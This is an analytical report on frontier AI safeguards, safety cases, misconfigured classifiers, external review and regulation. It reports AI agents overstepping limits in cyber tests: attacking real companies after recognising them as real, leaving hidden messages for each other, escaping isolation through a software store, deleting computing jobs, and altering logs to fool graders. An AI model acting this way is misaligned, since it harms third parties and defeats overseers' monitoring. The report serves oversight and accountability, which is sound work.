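The 85 percent figure measures only the benefit to legitimate users. Anthropic says the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research, but gives no rate. The update may have barely reduced safety, especially if most of the questions it now allows are about lab results and symptoms, but the announcement does not give enough information to check.

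### From effort to risk

Even a reliable estimate of 30 hours per jailbreak does not show how many attacks the safeguards would prevent. The AI Security Institute sets out a process for deciding whether safeguards are good enough. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent, against which attackers and under which assumptions. It then lists its safeguards, which should include some that block harmful behaviour, some that control access to the system, and some that keep the others effective over time. It gathers evidence with help from outsiders and plans regular retests. Finally, it judges whether the safeguards, evidence and retesting plans are sufficient.

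The process does not include a way to convert hours of effort into risk. Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from UK AISI and Redwood Research, propose one for a hypothetical developer. They consider a novice attacker who has less than $30,000 and spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Google DeepMind outlined a similar kind of safety case in less detail in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

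A red team works through a representative set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how long each member takes to get a given number of answers. A separate team estimates how much time attackers would lose to account bans. The developer then treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose that an attacker needs r answers and can use Q of them a day. With an unguarded assistant, this takes r/Q days. If getting round the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

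p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

where p(t) is the chance of success after t days. The attacker makes the same progress as before, but later, and some attackers will give up in the meantime. The expected yearly harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the average chance of success and the damage from each success. Subtracting the harm expected without the assistant gives the added risk.

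Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices make 100 attempts a year, and that half of the novices give up after three months and the other half after six. Suppose also that the safeguards double the time everything takes.

| | Chance of success in three months | Chance of success in six months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03 |
| Unguarded assistant | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
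| Guarded assistant | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.06 |

With safeguards, six months of work achieves what three months would achieve without them, so the chance of success falls from 0.3 to 0.1 percent. The assistant adds 0.17 successes a year without safeguards, or about one every six years, and 0.03 a year with them, or about one every 33 years.

A real developer would have to fill in the model from these sources:

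| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Measured by the red team, then extrapolated |
| Time lost to account bans | Partly measured, with expert judgement about illegal methods |
| Chance of success with an unguarded assistant | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| Useful requests per day | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| Chance of success without an assistant | Expert judgement |
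| Number of attempts a year | Expert judgement |
| How long attackers persist | Expert judgement |
| Damage from each success | Expert judgement |

Most of the inputs to the risk calculation are therefore guesses, even though the red team's measurements are careful. If there are ten times as many misuse attempts as the experts think, the risk is ten times higher, and red-teaming would not reveal the error. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model. Its main practical benefit is probably that the developer has to write the guesses down.

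The model also assumes that every attacker has to work to beat the safeguards, but one person can find a jailbreak and publish it. In the example, a published universal jailbreak would raise the expected number of successes from 0.06 back towards 0.20. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore keeps the red team working after release, searches the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks, and fixes the problem or restricts access within a month. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still had months of work to do. They concede that the approach doesn't suit harms that an attacker could cause quickly or with only a few answers.

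Anthropic made a less formal version of this argument in February. It expects a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact. It knew of none that had been publicly available since May 2025, and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It was less confident in its safeguards if a novice could get a usable plan in a single session. Its $45,000 reward is more than the entire budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice, so people who find jailbreaks have a reason to report them rather than sell them, but they could still sell to several buyers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company later raised its risk rating after discovering that classifiers had not been running on some traffic.

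### How much does an assistant help a novice?

The best public evidence on how an assistant affects a novice's chance of success is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

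Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Nine successes are too few to tell whether the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with the models and 19 percent without them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

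Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 69 percent of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The language model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

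Written tests had suggested a larger effect. In a trial that Anthropic reported, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Some used a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards, and they scored 63 percent on average, about 2.5 times the score of those with only the internet. All the plans contained critical errors. Claude Opus 4 was also available in the laboratory trial, so the contrast fits Hong and colleagues' view that written tests may overstate practical help, although plan scores and laboratory success rates measure different things. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model.

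In the invented example above, the assistant without safeguards made success almost seven times as likely. If the true ratio were 2.62, the top of the trial's range, the assistant without safeguards would add about 0.05 successes a year instead of 0.17. But the ratio is for one task, and small advantages could multiply over a project with many tasks. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

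The laboratory trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices an enormous advantage, but it shows much less about newer models and is a poor reason to weaken the safeguards on those released a year later. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", whereas the trial tested novices. In September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, but that it fell short of replacing the rare experts needed for a new one. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* urged the company to run more tests with human participants.

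### Published weights

Classifiers, log review and account controls all run on the developer's servers, so they do not protect a model whose weights the developer has published. The model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it with a little further training. The developer cannot fix a jailbreak in copies that people have already downloaded. It also cannot restrict access to those copies within a month, which Clymer and colleagues' safety case requires.

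Removing dangerous material from the training data is a more lasting safeguard, because the model never learns from that material. Anthropic removed some for Claude Opus 4.6, but considers it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could effectively undo this through further training. Someone who stole the weights could do anything with them that they could do with published weights. Anthropic believes its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but does not claim this for sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers.

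The developer of an open model therefore has to argue either that the model lacks dangerous capabilities or that society can withstand their misuse. Clymer and colleagues mention the second argument but leave it out of their safety case. That argument might rely, for example, on using AI to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers exploit them.

Improvements in open models can also lower a closed model's marginal risk, even as the total risk from AI increases. A novice who cannot get past the closed model's safeguards can use a better open model instead, so the novice's chance of success without the closed model rises.

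## When the safeguard in use differs from the safeguard that was tested

Red-team results for a classifier apply only to traffic that passes through it, and a company runs the same model in many setups. Customers use it through a website or an API, contractors rate its answers, employees give it work on internal computers, and outside evaluators attack it. Each setup has its own settings for filters, logging and network access, so a test of one may not support a claim about the others.

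A safeguard that is missing from some routes can let through far more harmful requests than its tested error rate suggests. Suppose a filter misses 0.1 percent of harmful requests in testing, but 1 percent of harmful requests arrive by a route where nobody has switched it on. The overall miss rate is then about 1.1 percent, eleven times the tested rate.

There are four ways in which the safeguard in use can fall short of the tested one:

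1. It is absent on some route to the model.
2. It is configured wrongly, as when a supposedly isolated computer has an internet connection.
3. It is weaker inside the company than outside, often on purpose.
4. It fails and nobody notices, so a fault that could have lasted an hour lasts for months.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It also gave contractors access to its models through human feedback platforms, where people talk to a model and judge its answers. The classifiers did not run on any of that traffic until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and there were around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which quoted Anthropic's August risk report. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

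The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. Blocking and logging were supposed to back each other up, but the flag switched off both, so anything the classifiers would have caught was neither blocked nor logged for a reviewer to see.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic's biological safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic acknowledges that such a person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

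To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to review the messages people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
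| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is fairly reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teaming ones. By the 3/n rule, finding no misuse in 30 transcripts is compatible with misuse in up to about 10 percent of that group, or some 35 to 40 transcripts. The transcripts of an attacker who had taken a red-teaming job would be in this group, because the job involves asking dangerous questions. The review's reliability also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 overlooked.

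Anthropic concluded more broadly that the discovery indicates "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is right because a gap is more likely to last eleven months at a company whose checks are poor, so finding one should reduce confidence in everything else those checks cover. In its February risk report, Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

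An outside tip in April 2026 alerted Anthropic to a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip, but the access had already been open for several weeks.

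### Tests that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that models in cybersecurity tests had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had switched off the safeguards they use in public products, because a test with the filters on would partly measure the filters. They relied on isolation instead, but their assumptions about it were wrong.

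| Company | What staff assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The test machines had no internet access | They had a live connection |
| Anthropic | The target company was fictional | A real company's website had the same name |
| OpenAI | Agents on separate tasks could not communicate | They left messages for each other in a shared software store |
| OpenAI | The store used the internet only to fetch software | Agents could make it send requests elsewhere |
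| OpenAI | Repairs in early July made it safe to resume testing | Agents were back on the internet within two days of the store's rebuilding |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's partner Irregular supplied the test environment. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

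Six runs led to break-ins at three organisations. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked the real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In another run, Mythos 5 published the malicious package described earlier, which was online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

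The earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own breach, and had found all three incidents by the next day. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributed them to operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better, because the open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why the model continued after recognising where it was.

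Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In August it added a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. When it checked transcripts of recent internal tests, it found that no model had broken out of its sandbox. Models had used various configuration errors, but none of these led to outside systems being compromised.

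Anthropic has asked outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated, and to monitor each run in real time. They should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still apply if someone misconfigures the machine. If the model has instead been told "You do not have internet access," that statement becomes false, and the model may treat whatever it finds online as part of the exercise.

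### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks seldom gave up, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed in their messages were among these 198. They began searching online for the solutions and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

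According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

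OpenAI had received several warnings by then, as its report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), make clear.

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
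| 5 July | The software store had crashed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the store, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | Staff investigated and made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

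OpenAI's failure therefore differed from the one on Anthropic's feedback platforms, where the same flag had silenced the alarm. OpenAI's alarms worked on 27 June and 5 July, but the responders treated the second as a server problem and fixed it without realising that the agents would look for another way out.

OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have detected the attack. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its programming product Codex cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1 percent of the original rate. The company also believes that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These results are useful, but OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so detecting that incident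 is an easier test than detecting a new one.

The repairs include virtual machines that separate the models' code from the host computer, two independent layers of network isolation and far wider monitoring. To address what happened on 27 June, OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September, so the repairs did not close every escape route.

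### Models at work inside the company

At a briefing on 29 September, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He thought this was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, but did not say which.

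Both companies had already acknowledged switching off safeguards for the capability tests that led to the break-ins. Companies have a good reason to remove safeguards for such tests, but the tests don't show how often employees use unprotected models for ordinary work.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blog's commentary on that report, describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging or monitoring this employee's use of AI. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm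 this.

Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping those checks. Its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. By the end of August, it had extended monitoring to most other internal work by its frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning mainly when its staff used them for programming. It now aims to monitor all work in which a model is connected to tools.

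Training is also a form of internal use, and its safeguards can be misconfigured. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning, because this could teach them to hide their reasoning. But it found that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of training runs to do so. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in use.

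### Checks on safeguards that are supposed to be running

An inventory of every route to a model would record which safeguards each route should have and who is responsible for them. It would have made someone ask about the feedback platforms, which the February risk report overlooked, and about tests run on a partner's machines. Anthropic's spring security drive missed these too, and the company admits that it left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The inventory should come from records of where the model is running, because people writing it from memory would leave out any routes they had forgotten.

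Someone then has to check that the safeguards on the list work. The simplest way is to send a test case, such as a request that the classifier is certain to block, through every route each day. This could have revealed the missing classifiers in a day instead of eleven months. The equivalent for a test machine is to try to open an outside web page before the run begins, a check that Anthropic's machines would have failed.

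OpenAI's test machines would probably have passed a check for direct internet access, because they had none. The agents got out through the software store. Finding an indirect route like this takes a more determined attempt, so Anthropic now wants evaluators to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. Anthropic also wants them to confirm that every task can be solved, because OpenAI's agents mostly looked for a way out when they were stuck.

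An alarm can also go off when classifiers stop refusing anything. If the 133 million exchanges were spread evenly over eleven months, there were about 400,000 a day. Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, which would have meant about 200 refusals a day. Contractors' conversations may differ from ordinary ones, but a single day without refusals should still have prompted someone to look. The alarm would have to get its traffic count from a separate system, because the flag that disabled the classifiers also disabled their log.

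Independent logs matter for the same reason. Anthropic could review the contractors' conversations afterwards because it had kept the transcripts separately from the classifier's records, but it had nothing to review for the agent that deleted the jobs. Logs also need protection from the models. Manning pointed out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI confirms that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool automatic graders. It reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of the models' actions changed the logs its graders and monitors see.

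None of these checks would have been enough at OpenAI without a rule about who must act on a warning. Staff who know that a test is supposed to involve hacking can explain almost any alert as part of the test.

### How much comfort to take from the disclosures

Most of these failures are public because the developers reported them. Anthropic's August report moderately reassured Mowshowitz, who would have expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal so many. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company that searches its records and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither, so the number of known failures is a poor way to rank developers.

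The measured harm was also limited. Nobody has found clear misuse of the unfiltered contractor access, the contractors who got the key did not obtain model weights or customer data, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. But outside help was part of the reason. The public registry's own security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package, and the developers discovered some of the problems only after a tip or another company's announcement.

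Outsiders still can't tell how complete the disclosures are. An instance of Mythos 5 reviewed Anthropic's draft risk report at the company's request, and the review it produced included the objection that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May and June. In his letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered his question about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year. He also objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim that production safeguards would have prevented the three break-ins, because the company had withheld the logs.

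## What outside reviewers and the law can verify

To check a developer's safety claims, outsiders need more than the logs that Casar complained about. Each kind of access lets them check different claims.

| What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model, including unreleased versions | Repeat the company's tests and try harder ones |
| Logs of the model at work | See whether the safeguards were running and what the model did outside tests |
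| Conversations with staff | Learn how the company reached its decisions and what its documents leave out |
| The full argument, without redactions | Judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence |
| The right to publish | Tell the public about disagreements |

One kind of access seldom makes up for the lack of another. The six outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro worked mostly from public documents, so they could find gaps in the argument but couldn't tell whether the company had filled them privately. A tester with access to Anthropic's public models could have attacked the biological classifiers for months without noticing that they were switched off for contractors.

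METR has had unusually broad access to several developers and has publicly described much of that access, so its reviews are the best available evidence of what outside review can achieve.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on automated research. The concern is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could greatly speed up work in dangerous fields, or on AI itself. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 runs roughly as follows:

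1. The model cannot easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for research in other fields.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from this model, or a less capable one, automating research in any field is therefore very low.

For the first step, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees rather than on tests, because its models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

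Anyone who put the chance at 1 percent or 49 percent would have chosen that answer, so even a unanimous result would have left open a risk of almost one in two. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people enter any percentage.

The result was also not unanimous, because five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR more accurately reported that, after the follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent and one of the five did not directly answer the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

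Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

The survey's wording may also have led people to give low answers, since its main table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR doubts that people can judge such questions well anyway, because its own trials with programmers made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work.

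Even with a better survey, the rest of the argument would still have had flaws. Research could speed up enormously without being fully automated, for example if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction. METR thinks AI research is probably an early proxy for other fields, but Anthropic gave no explicit argument for this.

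### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had evidence from outside Anthropic's report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

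The verdict on the conclusion mattered most to someone wondering in May whether to worry about Opus 4.6, but whether Anthropic had good grounds to release the model in February depends on the evidence, and at that time there was no record of months of public use. There will also be no such record for any model the company uses only internally.

METR's grading can hide how serious a report's flaws are. It called several issues "significant" but none "critical", a grade it reserves for flaws that make it significantly disagree with the key conclusion. Because outside evidence had already settled that conclusion, METR was unlikely to call any flaw in the report critical. METR acknowledges that it might have done so for some issues without that evidence.

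The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document with the survey questions, an internal review and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. The team could discuss these with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information and METR to say whether it had, but Anthropic redacted nothing.

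Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the whole review. It let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto hard to hide. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. Even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious, though METR still published a review that found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

### From checking an argument to building one

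METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about sabotage, and the three reviews follow a pattern.

| Review | Did METR agree that the risk was low or very low? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | Simple misaligned reasoning might escape notice |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Yes, but weeks of public use added to its confidence | The model may have recognised the tests |
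| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Yes, relying substantially on outside evidence | The survey showed little |

In 2025 Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that the claim did not specify which tasks it covered, and probably did not apply to simple thoughts such as "this is a test". METR said the model could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would miss, but thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited. METR had read Anthropic's report with and without redactions, so it could also say that the redactions were justified on balance. Ordinary readers could not have checked this.

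METR lists the eight routes to sabotage that the March report considered, including planting back doors in software to help future models and sabotaging decisions inside major governments. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's behavioural tests were. Apart from the problem of models recognising tests, METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more.

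In both 2026 reviews, METR used evidence that became available only after release. This is what one would expect if pre-release evidence gets weaker as models become more capable, though three reviews on two subjects are too few to establish a trend.

In these reviews, METR critiqued a case that Anthropic had written. A reviewer of such a case can find a faulty step in the argument, but is less likely to find a danger that the company never considered. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally.

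METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It considered what agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to stop, and it expected this to change substantially within months. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July is consistent with this warning, although the agents were not a rogue deployment by METR's definition because staff had started them.

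The four companies could not veto this report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with the developers. It stands by its conclusions, but these choices make a lack of criticism of any one company only weak evidence in that company's favour.

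### How specific the companies' policies are

Outside reviewers often start with companies' safety frameworks, which describe how the companies will manage severe risks. Reviewers can check whether a company kept a promise only if the promise is specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

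Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
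| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the largest gap, perhaps because companies can borrow its methods from other industries. They don't need new science to appoint a senior risk officer or set up an internal audit, yet the median score for having such an officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, which fits the evidence that nobody yet knows how to turn test results into estimates of harm.

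No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and several measured their own risk relative to their competitors'. If a company promises only to consider a pause, an auditor can hardly show that it broke the promise.

The scores measure documents, so a company might behave better or worse than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and the role of subjective judgement. They published a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion so that others can check their judgements. The criteria follow a scheme that some of the same researchers had proposed, and another group might weight them differently. The exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that the commitments are vague.

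### What the law asks companies to prove

Laws can make companies do several things that are easy to confuse. The weapons filter from the earlier safety case shows the difference.

| Legal duty | What the developer must do | What compliance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | State how it tests the filter | It has a policy |
| Follow the policy | Run the tests it promised | It did what it promised, however little that was |
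| Undergo an audit | Let an outsider check the tests and records | The records are right, as far as the auditor could see |
| Show that the safeguard works | Demonstrate that attacks succeed less often than a stated limit | The filter meets the limit under the tested conditions |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, mainly requires developers to publish a policy and follow it. Stelling and colleagues explain that large developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use internally. A developer faces a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

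Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get powers to verify their claims. This is reasonable when nobody knows which rules would work. But a regulator also needs people who can verify the claims, and Singer and colleagues think California has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In implementing the law, California must also choose how detailed companies' risk management frameworks have to be.

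SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk management criteria. The regulator can then check the framework against these criteria instead of relying only on the provider's promises. But a framework can meet every criterion without showing that the provider's filter stops attackers.

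In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. The company still manages severe risks under its older Preparedness Framework, which includes internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. Keeping the two documents separate makes it easier for regulators to find what the law requires, but it might also let OpenAI argue that the more demanding promises in the older document are not legally binding.

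At the federal level, the United States has a voluntary accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) describes the accord as legally unenforceable, so a company can hire a weak auditor, or none, without breaking the law.

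A legal duty to show that safeguards work would benefit the public most, but it would be the hardest to write. Legislators would have to choose an acceptable failure rate and a test that predicts how well safeguards withstand real attacks. If they chose a bad test, companies would have a legal reason to optimise for it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. OpenAI promised to do the same. The Reuters article *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of Anthropic's accord with METR, announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged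 information or model architecture.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what was removed. Five months earlier, Anthropic had held a veto over METR's review of its survey. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

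METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less freedom. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report under these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute.

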